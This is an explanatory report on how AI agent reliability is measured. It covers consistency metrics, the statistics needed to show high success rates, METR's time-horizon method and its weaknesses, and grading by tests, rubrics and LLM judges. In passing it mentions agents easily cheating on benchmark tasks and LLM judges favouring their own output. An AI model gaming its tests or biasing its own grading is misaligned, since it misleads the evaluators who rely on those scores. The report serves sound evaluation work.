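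Users need different mixtures of qualities from an agent, but a single reliability score weights those qualities the same way for everyone. A company that runs an identical invoice check every night needs the same result each time and hardly cares about rewording. A public chatbot has to handle the same request in thousands of wordings. Two agents on the Princeton tracker share an overall score of 0.84, but one scores 0.81 for outcome consistency and 0.85 for prompt robustness, while the other scores 0.71 and 0.95. Other things being equal, the first is the better choice for the invoice check and the second for the chatbot. For creative work, a user may even want an agent that takes a different approach each time.

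The required level of reliability also depends on whether a person checks the work. According to Princeton University's *Key Findings*, moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant, because a person reviews its output, but unacceptable for an unattended customer-service agent, because its mistakes reach customers directly.

Rabanser and colleagues accept much of this. They offer equal weights only as a default, advise users to look at the metrics that matter for their application, and suggest that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before deploying an agent. The overall score is therefore more useful for tracking the field over time than for choosing an agent.

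### Why the same agent succeeds once and fails the next time

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, studied what causes inconsistency in agents that operate a desktop computer by reading the screen, clicking and typing. They tested agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in ordinary desktop and web software. An agent built on GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten attempts on about 78% of the tasks, but succeeded in all ten on only about 36%.

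Each experiment changed one condition and ran every task three times before the change and three times after. Comparing each task with itself removes the differences in difficulty between tasks. If b tasks become reliable (three successes out of three) and c tasks stop being reliable, McNemar's test statistic is (b − c)²/(b + c). A value above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. For example, if 30 tasks become reliable and 10 stop, the value is 10, which is strong evidence of a real improvement. If 110 become reliable and 90 stop, the net gain is still 20 tasks, but the value is only 2. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test instead compares the number of successes on each task, so it picks up smaller changes, such as a rise from one success to two.

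One possible cause of inconsistent results is the randomness in how a model chooses its words. The researchers removed this randomness by making three smaller models always choose the most likely next token. Two of them then completed about 20 more tasks reliably, but the third completed 20 fewer, and all three still gave inconsistent results. Small differences on the computer can also change what an agent does. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the desktop, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reliably completed a net 20 fewer tasks.

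Clearer instructions helped more consistently. An ambiguous request allows several reasonable readings, and an agent may pick a different one each time. When the researchers rewrote the instructions to state what would count as success, the share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58% for GPT-5, from 61% to 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 36% to 38% for Kimi 2.5. Some of the inconsistency in a benchmark's results therefore comes from its instructions. However, the rewrites drew on the program that grades the tasks, so part of the gain may come from telling the agent what the grader checks.

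The last cause was planning. Agents often chose a different strategy on each run, and some strategies were more fragile than others. Forcing the agent to reuse a plan it had written in advance had little effect. A plan based on what had worked and failed in earlier runs raised GPT-5 from 58% to 65% after two rounds and Kimi from 38% to 42%, but Claude did slightly worse. This method also requires knowing which earlier runs succeeded, which is hard when the work has no answer key.

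### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

Inconsistency also appears on single questions that need no tools or long plans. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 simple questions written by researchers at Google, such as how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants, which might change the names or the layout of a picture.

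Each of 18 models answered every version of a question six times. The strictest score, family pass^4, is the chance that a model answers all four versions in a family correctly four times each, for sixteen correct answers in total. It is the product of the four versions' pass^4 scores. A single mistake in a model's 24 answers lowers the family's score from 100% to 33%, because the version with the mistake has a pass^4 of C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15.

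The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but their family pass^4 averaged 86%. The table shows how the differences between models grow as the requirement gets stricter.

| Model | Single try | Same question, 4 times | Four versions, 4 times each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
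| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes are concentrated on a few questions, so it gives sixteen correct answers in a row much more often than the about 70% of the time (0.978^16) expected if its mistakes fell at random. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the rest came from questions that it got wrong only sometimes.

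The comparison within each model is a firmer result than the 86% average. Models' error rates are small on single tries but much larger when every answer has to be right. The average covers only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so it doesn't estimate how models do on easy questions in general. People working with pen and paper answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the full set. The researchers didn't give them the variants or repeat any question, so the results don't show that people are more consistent than models.

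Pass@k can fail to show progress in reliability. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 used its highest reasoning effort instead of a low one, its family pass^4 rose from 35% to 68%, but its chance of getting at least one of the sixteen answers right was close to 100% at both settings.

### How many runs it takes to show 99% success

Six or eight runs of a task can reveal an unreliable agent, but they can't show that an agent is highly reliable. An agent with a true success rate of p completes n independent runs without a failure with probability p^n. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is above 99%, an evaluator needs a clean record so long that an agent at 99% would achieve it less than 5% of the time:

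0.99^n < 0.05, so n > ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The evaluator therefore needs 299 successes in a row. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a quick approximation, 3/0.01 = 300.

| Success rate to be shown | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
| 98% | 149 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

By the same reasoning, eight successes in eight attempts show only that the success rate is above about 69%, and twenty in twenty show only that it is above about 86%.

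Many good agents would fail such a test. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. If the evaluator decides beforehand to allow one failure, the test requires 473 runs.

Doing 300 runs is practical for a short task with an automatic grader. For a long report that takes an expert an hour to grade, grading 300 runs would take 300 hours, or more than seven working weeks, for one version of one agent. The expert's grading would also have to be almost perfect, because wrongly rejecting 1% of good reports would make a flawless agent appear to fail about three times in 300 runs.

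### Why repeating one task is not enough

The 299 runs show 99% success only on the set of tasks the evaluator sampled from. If every run repeats the same refund request, the runs show that the agent can handle that request but give little evidence that it can handle another customer's. To make a claim about refunds in general, the evaluator needs a random sample of refund requests.

Even a small change to a task can make models fail. In one family of questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same version but rarely failed the other three. An evaluator who tested only one of those three would have missed the problem, even after a thousand repetitions.

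*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) separates the two sources of variation in a score, which are differences between tasks and differences between runs of the same task. If an evaluator samples T tasks at random and runs each K times, the standard error of the average success rate (its typical distance from the true value) is

√(B/T + W/(TK))

where B is the variance of the success rate between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of one task. More runs per task shrink only the second term. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 60% of the time on the other half. Its average is 80%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.12. The table shows four ways to spend 300 runs on this agent.

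| Tasks | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 2.3 points |
| 30 | 10 | 4.2 points |
| 10 | 30 | 6.6 points |
| 1 | 300 | 20 points |

Running 300 different tasks once each is best for estimating the average success rate. But the evaluator then can't tell a steady agent from an erratic one, because each task gives a single pass or fail. Only repeated runs can separate B from W. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) runs each task five times and calculates B/(B + W), the share of the variation that comes from differences between tasks. This share is 1 for the steady agent, 0 for the erratic one and 0.25 for the agent in the table. To measure both the average and the consistency, an evaluator needs many tasks and at least a few runs of each.

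Bank-World shows how much less certain a success rate is when it comes from a small number of tasks. In its other set of tasks, where the agent receives a single assignment, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 110 of 200 attempts, or 55%. The agent attempted each of 25 tasks eight times, and Rupawalla took this into account to get a 95% confidence interval of 39.5% to 70%. If all 200 attempts had been independent, the interval would have been about 48% to 62%.

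## How is ability on long tasks measured, and why has that become harder?

METR measures an agent's ability on long tasks by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. A time horizon is easier to understand than a benchmark score for someone who doesn't know the benchmark, because most people can picture an afternoon's work. Human time also works as a unit across a wide range of ability. GPT-2, from 2019, had a time horizon of a few seconds at most, while Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had one of about 12 hours.

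The measure was close to its limit at 12 hours, because METR had few tasks that the best agents couldn't do. METR has since added much longer tasks, but timing people on them is so slow and expensive that most of the task lengths are estimates.

### From timed people to a curve

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program scores the result. The suite METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, each of which would take a person from about a second to 30 hours.

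METR pays professionals with an average of about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. About four people attempt a typical task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks and used a time supplied by an expert instead.

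METR times people who have little or no background on each task. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours, and someone who already knew the project would probably be faster.

The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. The predicted chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

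where h is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve depends on the logarithm of human time, so going from one hour to two reduces the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty.

A program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. Similar tasks tend to have similar results, so METR divides each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. A family of 16 similar tasks then counts as much as four unrelated ones.

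Solving the formula for t gives the time horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 1 hour, meaning that it succeeds on half of ten-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve then has a slope of about 0.6 and predicts success on about 30% of 40-hour tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had roughly this slope, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of a little over one hour.

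A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 10 hours. People often misread it as the time an agent can work alone, but agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The figure also applies only to the kind of work in the test suite. In its note on the limits of the measure, METR reports that horizons in mathematics are similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter.

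### Why there is no 99% horizon

The 50% horizon doesn't determine an agent's success rate on much shorter tasks. A logistic curve and a constant-hazard curve, which assumes the same chance of failure in every minute, can have the same 50% horizon but very different 99% horizons. The table compares three curves with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| Success rate | Constant hazard | Logistic, slope 0.6 | Logistic, slope 1.2 |
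|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 1 hour | 3.1 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 17 seconds | 13 minutes |

The logistic curve can give a 99% horizon much shorter or somewhat longer than a constant hazard does, depending on the slope. Raising the slope from 0.6 to 0.7 triples the 99% horizon without changing the 50% horizon.

METR therefore doesn't publish 99% horizons. It estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths. That is close to the 299 flawless runs needed to show 99% success. The tasks have to be diverse because success on one kind of task is weak evidence of success on other kinds. If each range covered one doubling of task length, going from one second to 30 hours would take 17 ranges and about 5,000 tasks.

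To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need far fewer than 1% of its tasks to be faulty. If mistakes in the tests made 2% of them impossible to pass, a perfect agent would score 98%, and METR would estimate a 99% horizon of zero for every model.

Even the 80% horizon depends partly on the 50% one, because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't fit the top, middle and bottom of the data separately, so an agent that gets better at its hardest tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. METR expects that 99% horizons have grown at about the same rate as the others, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This is plausible, but it depends on the slope staying roughly the same from model to model, and METR has too few tasks to check the curve at 99%.

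### How the suite ran out of hard tasks

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* introduced the measure in March 2025 with 170 tasks, which were enough to show a steady trend. The time experts needed for a task strongly predicted whether a model would succeed, and the best models' 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By the end of 2025, though, the best agents could do most of the tasks.

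METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, describes the first expansion. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

| | Original suite | January 2026 suite |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 170 | 228 |
| Tasks of 8 hours or more | 14 | 31 |
| Of those, timed with people | 6 | 5 |
| 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 hours | 5.3 hours |
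| 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.8 to 21 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |

The interval for Claude Opus 4.5 narrowed because the new suite had more long tasks. But people had successfully completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates.

Changing the tasks also changed the scores of existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes these shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. Because estimates fell for older models and rose for newer ones, apparent progress since 2023 increased from 4.6-fold a year on the original suite to about 6.9-fold on the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably cover a slightly different range of difficulty.

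The larger suite stayed hard enough for only a few weeks. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four reliably.

METR calculates these intervals by repeatedly resampling task families, tasks and attempts at random from its data, fitting a new curve to each sample, and reporting the range that covers the middle 95% of the results. If a sample leaves out most of the tasks that the agent failed, it doesn't show where success drops below half, and the fitted horizon can be far longer than the longest task. The upper limit of 66 hours is more than twice the length of any task in the suite.

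In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

### How a better record can lower the score

Because there are so few hard tasks, results on easy tasks can change a strong agent's time horizon. In a research note from March 2026, METR altered Claude Opus 4.6's data to show it passing every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results were better than the real ones, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

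The cause is the shape of the logistic curve. A steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make it fit poorly, and the fitted curve ends up shallower. A shallow curve also falls slowly at the long end, where there are no tasks over 30 hours to correct it, so it crosses 50% later. Without the failures on short tasks, the fitted curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, while the 50% horizon shrank.

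A mistake in METR's own program had a similar effect. Until 3 March 2026, the program penalised steep slopes, which made every curve slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, but had less effect on earlier models.

The same research note tests other reasonable ways to do the analysis. The table gives their effects on the 50% horizon.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
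|---|---|
| A different selection of tasks | Often up to twice or half as long |
| A different type of curve | Up to 35% shorter for recent models |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% shorter for Claude Opus 4.6; usually within 5–10% for others |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Perhaps 30% shorter for the best models, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |

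When METR left out the public tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the drop came from four publicly available machine-learning research problems, on which the model did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on these problems, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorised them. The problems reward repeated optimisation, which the model seems to be good at generally. METR explains the drop by saying that a few tasks can have a large effect on the horizon of a model near the limit of the suite.

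The human times are also rough. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. With errors this large, the tasks listed as longest are likely to rank that high partly because someone overestimated their length. An agent that passes them then appears to have a longer horizon than it does.

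Nearly all of these changes shorten Claude Opus 4.6's horizon, so the estimate of 12 hours was probably somewhat too high. Most of the alternative results still fall inside the interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR considers task selection a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

### Tasks of up to 200 hours

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks, the longest of which would take a person an estimated 200 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the 50% horizon doubles every 3.6 months, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, with a range of about fivefold to fiftyfold. The seven-month doubling time that METR reported in 2025 is outside the interval.

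METR obtained human baselines for only three of the new long tasks, at $200 to $350 an hour. At those rates, one person's attempt at a 200-hour task costs $40,000 to $70,000 and takes five weeks of full-time work. Four attempts, the usual number in the earlier suite, would cost $160,000 to $280,000. Failed attempts add to the cost, because METR's established method uses only the times of people who succeed. The lengths of most of the new tasks are therefore estimates, as were those of most tasks over 8 hours in the earlier suite.

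Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information relayed by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. In January Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026, and in March she raised her guess to more than 100 hours. METR's update also includes more open-ended tasks that need judgment, on which models did worse than people (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

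Cotra also doubts that human working time is the right unit for projects that take several weeks. A one-hour debugging job is almost impossible to split between people, but in a month-long project to build an online shop, one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory system. If most large projects are bundles of shorter tasks, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to complete projects of any size, with some agents managing others. A 200-hour horizon would then be weak evidence of whether an agent can do a 2,000-hour project.

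She expects this would only partly work. Projects go better when everyone understands the whole, and dividing a six-month project so cleanly that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring how long a large team would need, because the work a team can't divide is the work that has to be done in order. But timing a whole team would presumably cost even more than timing one person.

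In its note on the limits of the measure, METR also points out that most projects that last for months involve other people, while the tasks in its earlier suite are self-contained and include no exchanges with a manager or a client. A three-year time horizon on such tasks could mean that an agent can replace an employee who gets regular feedback, or that it can do the whole job alone, and no result on the suite could show which.

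### Whether human time tracks difficulty

The time horizon depends on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for agents as they take people longer. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In METR's curve, difficulty rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a spline, a flexible curve that could bend to fit the data but could not make longer tasks easier.

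They also used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each test-taker's ability and each question's difficulty together. If even strong models fail a task, its estimated difficulty goes up, however quickly people finish it. Comparing these difficulties with the times people took shows how well one predicts the other.

Across the whole suite, the time a task took humans predicted well how hard it was for models, but difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needs to improve much less to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

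To check that the new curves weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Their two statistical models had lower average errors than a version of METR's curve on all 12 measures they used. Most of the improvement came from AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. For the strongest AI models, the curves were nearly identical. The spline therefore changes the estimates for older AI models more than those for recent ones, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

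Their model also gives each AI an ability score, which isn't in units of time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the researchers' corrected horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of how much ability has grown, even where the number of minutes is wrong.

Their analysis also found that agents are more consistent from run to run than METR's type of curve would suggest. If every run were an independent trial at the success rate the curve predicts, all of an agent's runs on a task would have the same result about 60% of the time. The actual figure was 83%, so the pattern METR found for GPT-5, which always passed or always failed many tasks, holds for agents in general.

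In October 2026, when METR's longest task took 30 hours, Nguyen and Fithian warned that the pattern might not hold for longer tasks, because difficulty could level off again or rise more steeply. If it levels off between 40 and 200 hours, a small improvement in ability would look like a huge jump in the time horizon. Their method could detect this on the new tasks, but only if the human times are good enough to compare with the difficulties.

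### Why the growth rate is firmer than the horizons

The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how far errors in the human times affect METR's results. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. The post instead carried the uncertainty in those times through to the time horizons and doubling times, which widened the 95% intervals for the horizons by 14%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%.

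One of the tests took into account people's failed attempts, which METR excludes. If someone gives up on a task after five hours, it probably takes a person like them longer than that. Including these attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. METR excludes them because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Both choices are defensible, and the difference between the resulting horizons is larger than most differences between successive models.

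The doubling time is more stable because an error that changes every task's human time by the same factor cancels out. If all the human times were half of what they should be, every horizon would also be half as long, but the horizon would still double in the same number of months. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend.

Even then, the effect depends on how much growth the trend covers. The longest of METR's original tasks were roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, a span of about 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thinks, the span would be 12 doublings and the doubling time would be about 8% longer. The horizon doubled only 6.5 times between the first GPT-4 (3.5 minutes) and Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours), so the same error there would lengthen the doubling time by 18%. The long-run growth is therefore well established,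 but the evidence that it has sped up since 2024 is weaker, because it depends on fewer doublings and on the tasks with the least reliable times.

ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people attempted the harder tasks. If they did, METR has underestimated how long those tasks would take a typical professional, and horizons have grown faster than its chart shows. If METR has instead overestimated how long the long tasks take, horizons have grown more slowly than the chart shows.

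Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the individual horizon estimates, because an error in a task's length affects every model that attempts it. A model with a horizon of 12 hours is clearly more capable on this kind of work than one with a horizon of 1 hour. But METR considers it pointless to ask whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

An error in the current horizon has a fairly small effect on forecasts. METR counts a month of human work as 167 hours. If the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours and it doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach 167 hours in about seven months. If their true horizon is only 20 hours, they will need one more doubling, for a total of about eleven months. Under the slower trend that METR reported in 2025, agents would reach 167 hours in 2030. These dates all assume a 50% success rate. With a slope of 0.6, the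 80% horizon is a tenth as long, so it would reach 167 hours about a year later.

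## How can work be graded when there is no answer key?

A program scores each task in METR's original time-horizon suite, but no program can score the quality of a market report. Evaluators can grade such a report against a rubric, compare it with a professional's version, or ask experts for their opinion. These methods cover more kinds of work than automatic tests do, but the grades are harder to verify.

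### Code that passes its tests

Automatic tests provide the strongest ground truth, and they let an evaluator grade thousands of attempts without asking an expert. Epoch AI explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports, the agent gets the code before the fix and a description of the problem, which is what a project's maintainer would see.

Tests can be too lenient and accept broken code, such as a login that rejects every password, or too strict and reject working code. OpenAI points out that developers write the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code) to confirm one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works just as well. Even accurate tests check only what the code does, not whether it is readable or follows the project's conventions.

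In August 2025, METR compared test results with human review on 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests about 38% of the time, but the reviewers found none of its work ready to merge into the project. The comparison covered one model, and the reviewers were METR's own staff.

In March, METR (2026) published a larger study with people who make this decision in real projects. Four active maintainers of three SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, covering 95 bug reports. The tests had passed 265 of the changes. METR also included 31 that had failed, to check whether the tests rejected good work. The maintainers reviewed the code on GitHub, as they normally do, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written it. They accepted each change or asked for revisions, and gave their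 main reason.

Maintainers' decisions are partly subjective. To measure this noise, METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' scores were still an average of 24 percentage points below their test scores. Without it, the gap was 35 points. These figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the AI changes that had passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones. Sometimes they objected only to the quality of the code, but in other cases the change broke something else or didn't fix the bug. The opposite mistake, where the tests rejected a valid fix, was rare. METR found it for only one of the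 27 bug reports it checked.

The 68% is based on only 47 human fixes, so its 95% interval is roughly 55% to 81%. METR's published intervals don't include this uncertainty. But even at 55%, the average gap would be about 18 points.

A fairer objection is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR accepts this and doesn't claim that the models couldn't pass review. It expects that better instructions would solve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old. The study is good evidence that work can pass the tests without being acceptable, but the gap may be quite different for current agents. METR also found weak signs that the gap was growing by 9.6 points a year. When METR counted only models that had been the best of their time, the estimate fell to 4.1 points,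 with a standard error of 12.1.

### Rubrics scored by people

A rubric breaks the question of whether a piece of work is good into narrower questions. For a market report, an expert might write criteria such as "gives last quarter's revenue correctly", "covers the main competitors" and "supports its growth forecast with evidence". Graders score the report on each criterion, and the evaluator adds up the scores or requires a pass on all of them. Experts who disagree about the whole report may still agree on most of the criteria, and the scores show where the report fell short.

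Averaging scores across criteria can hide a serious error. Suppose a report meets 19 of 20 criteria but gives a revenue figure ten times too high. Its average score would be 95%, even though no client could use it. Making the revenue criterion mandatory would solve this, but evaluators can only do that for mistakes they anticipate. A report can also meet every criterion and still mislead its readers in a way the rubric doesn't cover.

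Detailed rubrics take a lot of expert time. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?* (2024) uses a collection of 320 short arguments that experts rated on 15 dimensions, including emotional appeal and overall quality. Rating them all requires 4,800 decisions from each expert, and an agent's report on a week of work is much longer than any of these arguments.

### An LLM judge in a hospital office

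An LLM judge can apply the same kind of rubric for much less money. It gets the work, the criteria and usually some reference material. CHI-Bench, a healthcare administration benchmark that Chen, Metelski and colleagues published in May 2026, combines such a judge with automatic checks.

Its 75 tasks cover three kinds of work. In prior authorisation, a doctor's office asks an insurer to approve a treatment. In utilisation management, the insurer decides whether to approve it. In care management, a nurse reviews a patient's records, contacts the patient and writes a care plan. The agent works in a simulation of 20 healthcare programs and has a handbook of 1,290 documents containing the rules. A person needs 21 steps on average to finish a task.

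Claude Opus 4.7 drafted the cases and the criteria, and linked each criterion to a written policy or to the rules of the simulated system. A human annotator then worked through each case in the simulation, and the record of that work became the ground truth. At least one practising healthcare worker and five of the paper's authors reviewed each record. The final set contains 75 of the 523 candidate tasks.

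When an agent finishes, a program compares the simulator's records with the expected result. An LLM judge grades the parts that need interpretation, such as letters and care plans. It votes three times on each criterion, and a criterion passes only if at least two votes are in favour. The attempt succeeds only if it passes both the program's checks and the judge's.

Repeated votes remove some of the judge's random errors. If each vote is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

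3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. This makes a large difference when an attempt has to meet many criteria. If there are ten, a flawless attempt passes all of them only 35% of the time with single votes (0.9^10) but 75% of the time with majority votes (0.972^10). However, votes don't help if the judge misunderstands a criterion, because it will probably make the same mistake all three times.

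The benchmark uses an LLM judge because expert grading would take too long. Chen and colleagues tested 30 combinations of model and harness on 75 tasks, three times each, for 6,750 attempts. If a nurse or doctor spent 15 minutes grading each attempt, the work would take almost 1,700 hours, or ten months full-time.

The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, succeeded in 28.0% of attempts, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 37%. It solved 18.7% of the tasks in all three attempts (pass^3). Its consistency differed greatly between the three kinds of work.

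| Kind of work | Single attempt | At least one of 3 | All 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior authorisation | 18.7% | 24% | 12% |
| Utilisation management | 41.3% | 44% | 40% |
| Care management | 24.0% | 48% | 4% |

On the insurer's decisions, repeating a task hardly ever changed the agent's result. In care management, the agent solved almost half of the tasks at least once but almost none every time. The agent may be erratic at this work, but some of the variation may also come from the simulated patient's replies or from the judge that grades the written care plan. Grading the same care plan several times would show how much the judge contributes.

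### Checking the judge against experts

Before trusting an LLM judge, an evaluator has experts grade a sample of the work the judge grades. Suppose an expert and the judge each grade the same 100 market reports, with these results.

| | Expert passes the report | Expert fails the report |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes the report | 16 | 8 |
| Judge fails the report | 4 | 72 |

They agree on 88 of the 100 reports. This sounds impressive, but most of the reports are bad, and a judge that failed every report without reading it would agree with the expert on 80. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for agreement by chance:

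kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The expert passes 20% of the reports and the judge passes 24%, so by chance they would agree on 0.20 × 0.24 + 0.80 × 0.76 = 65.6% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.656)/(1 − 0.656) ≈ 0.65, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The table also gives the judge's sensitivity and false-pass rate, which matter more than kappa for measuring success. The judge passed 16 of the 20 good reports, so its sensitivity is 80%. It also passed 8 of the 80 bad ones, so its false-pass rate is 10%.

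These numbers are calculated as if the expert were correct, but experts also disagree with each other. If two experts agree on 75% of reports, a judge that agrees with each of them 74% of the time is about as good as a third expert, and nobody could confirm that it is better. For this reason, the 2024 paper on argument quality treats people and models as separate groups of graders and measures agreement within each group as well as between them. A judge's agreement with one expert is hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports how often experts agree with each other.

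*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 with human experts at judging which of two chatbot answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But the answers were short, and a judge that agrees with experts on a page of text may not agree with them on a 60-page report.

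The same paper describes three biases. The first is position bias. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in only about 65% of cases. Second, some judges preferred longer answers that contained no new information. Third, GPT-4 and an early version of Claude seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to establish this. In November 2026, Epoch AI found that newer models preferred their own output to better human work on tasks from its staff.

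Evaluators can reduce position bias by asking for each comparison twice, once in each order, and counting only verdicts that agree. They can reduce self-preference by using a judge from a different company than the agent, or several judges from different companies. They can also train the judge. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports that simple fine-tuning can bring out models' ability to evaluate arguments in fields such as philosophy and AI safety strategy. Whatever the method, evaluators have to compare the judge's verdicts with experts' again when the agents improve. Newer agents may make subtler mistakes that the same judge misses, which would raise its false-pass rate.

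### How a judge's errors change the score

An agent's measured success rate depends on how often it succeeds and on both kinds of error that the judge makes:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

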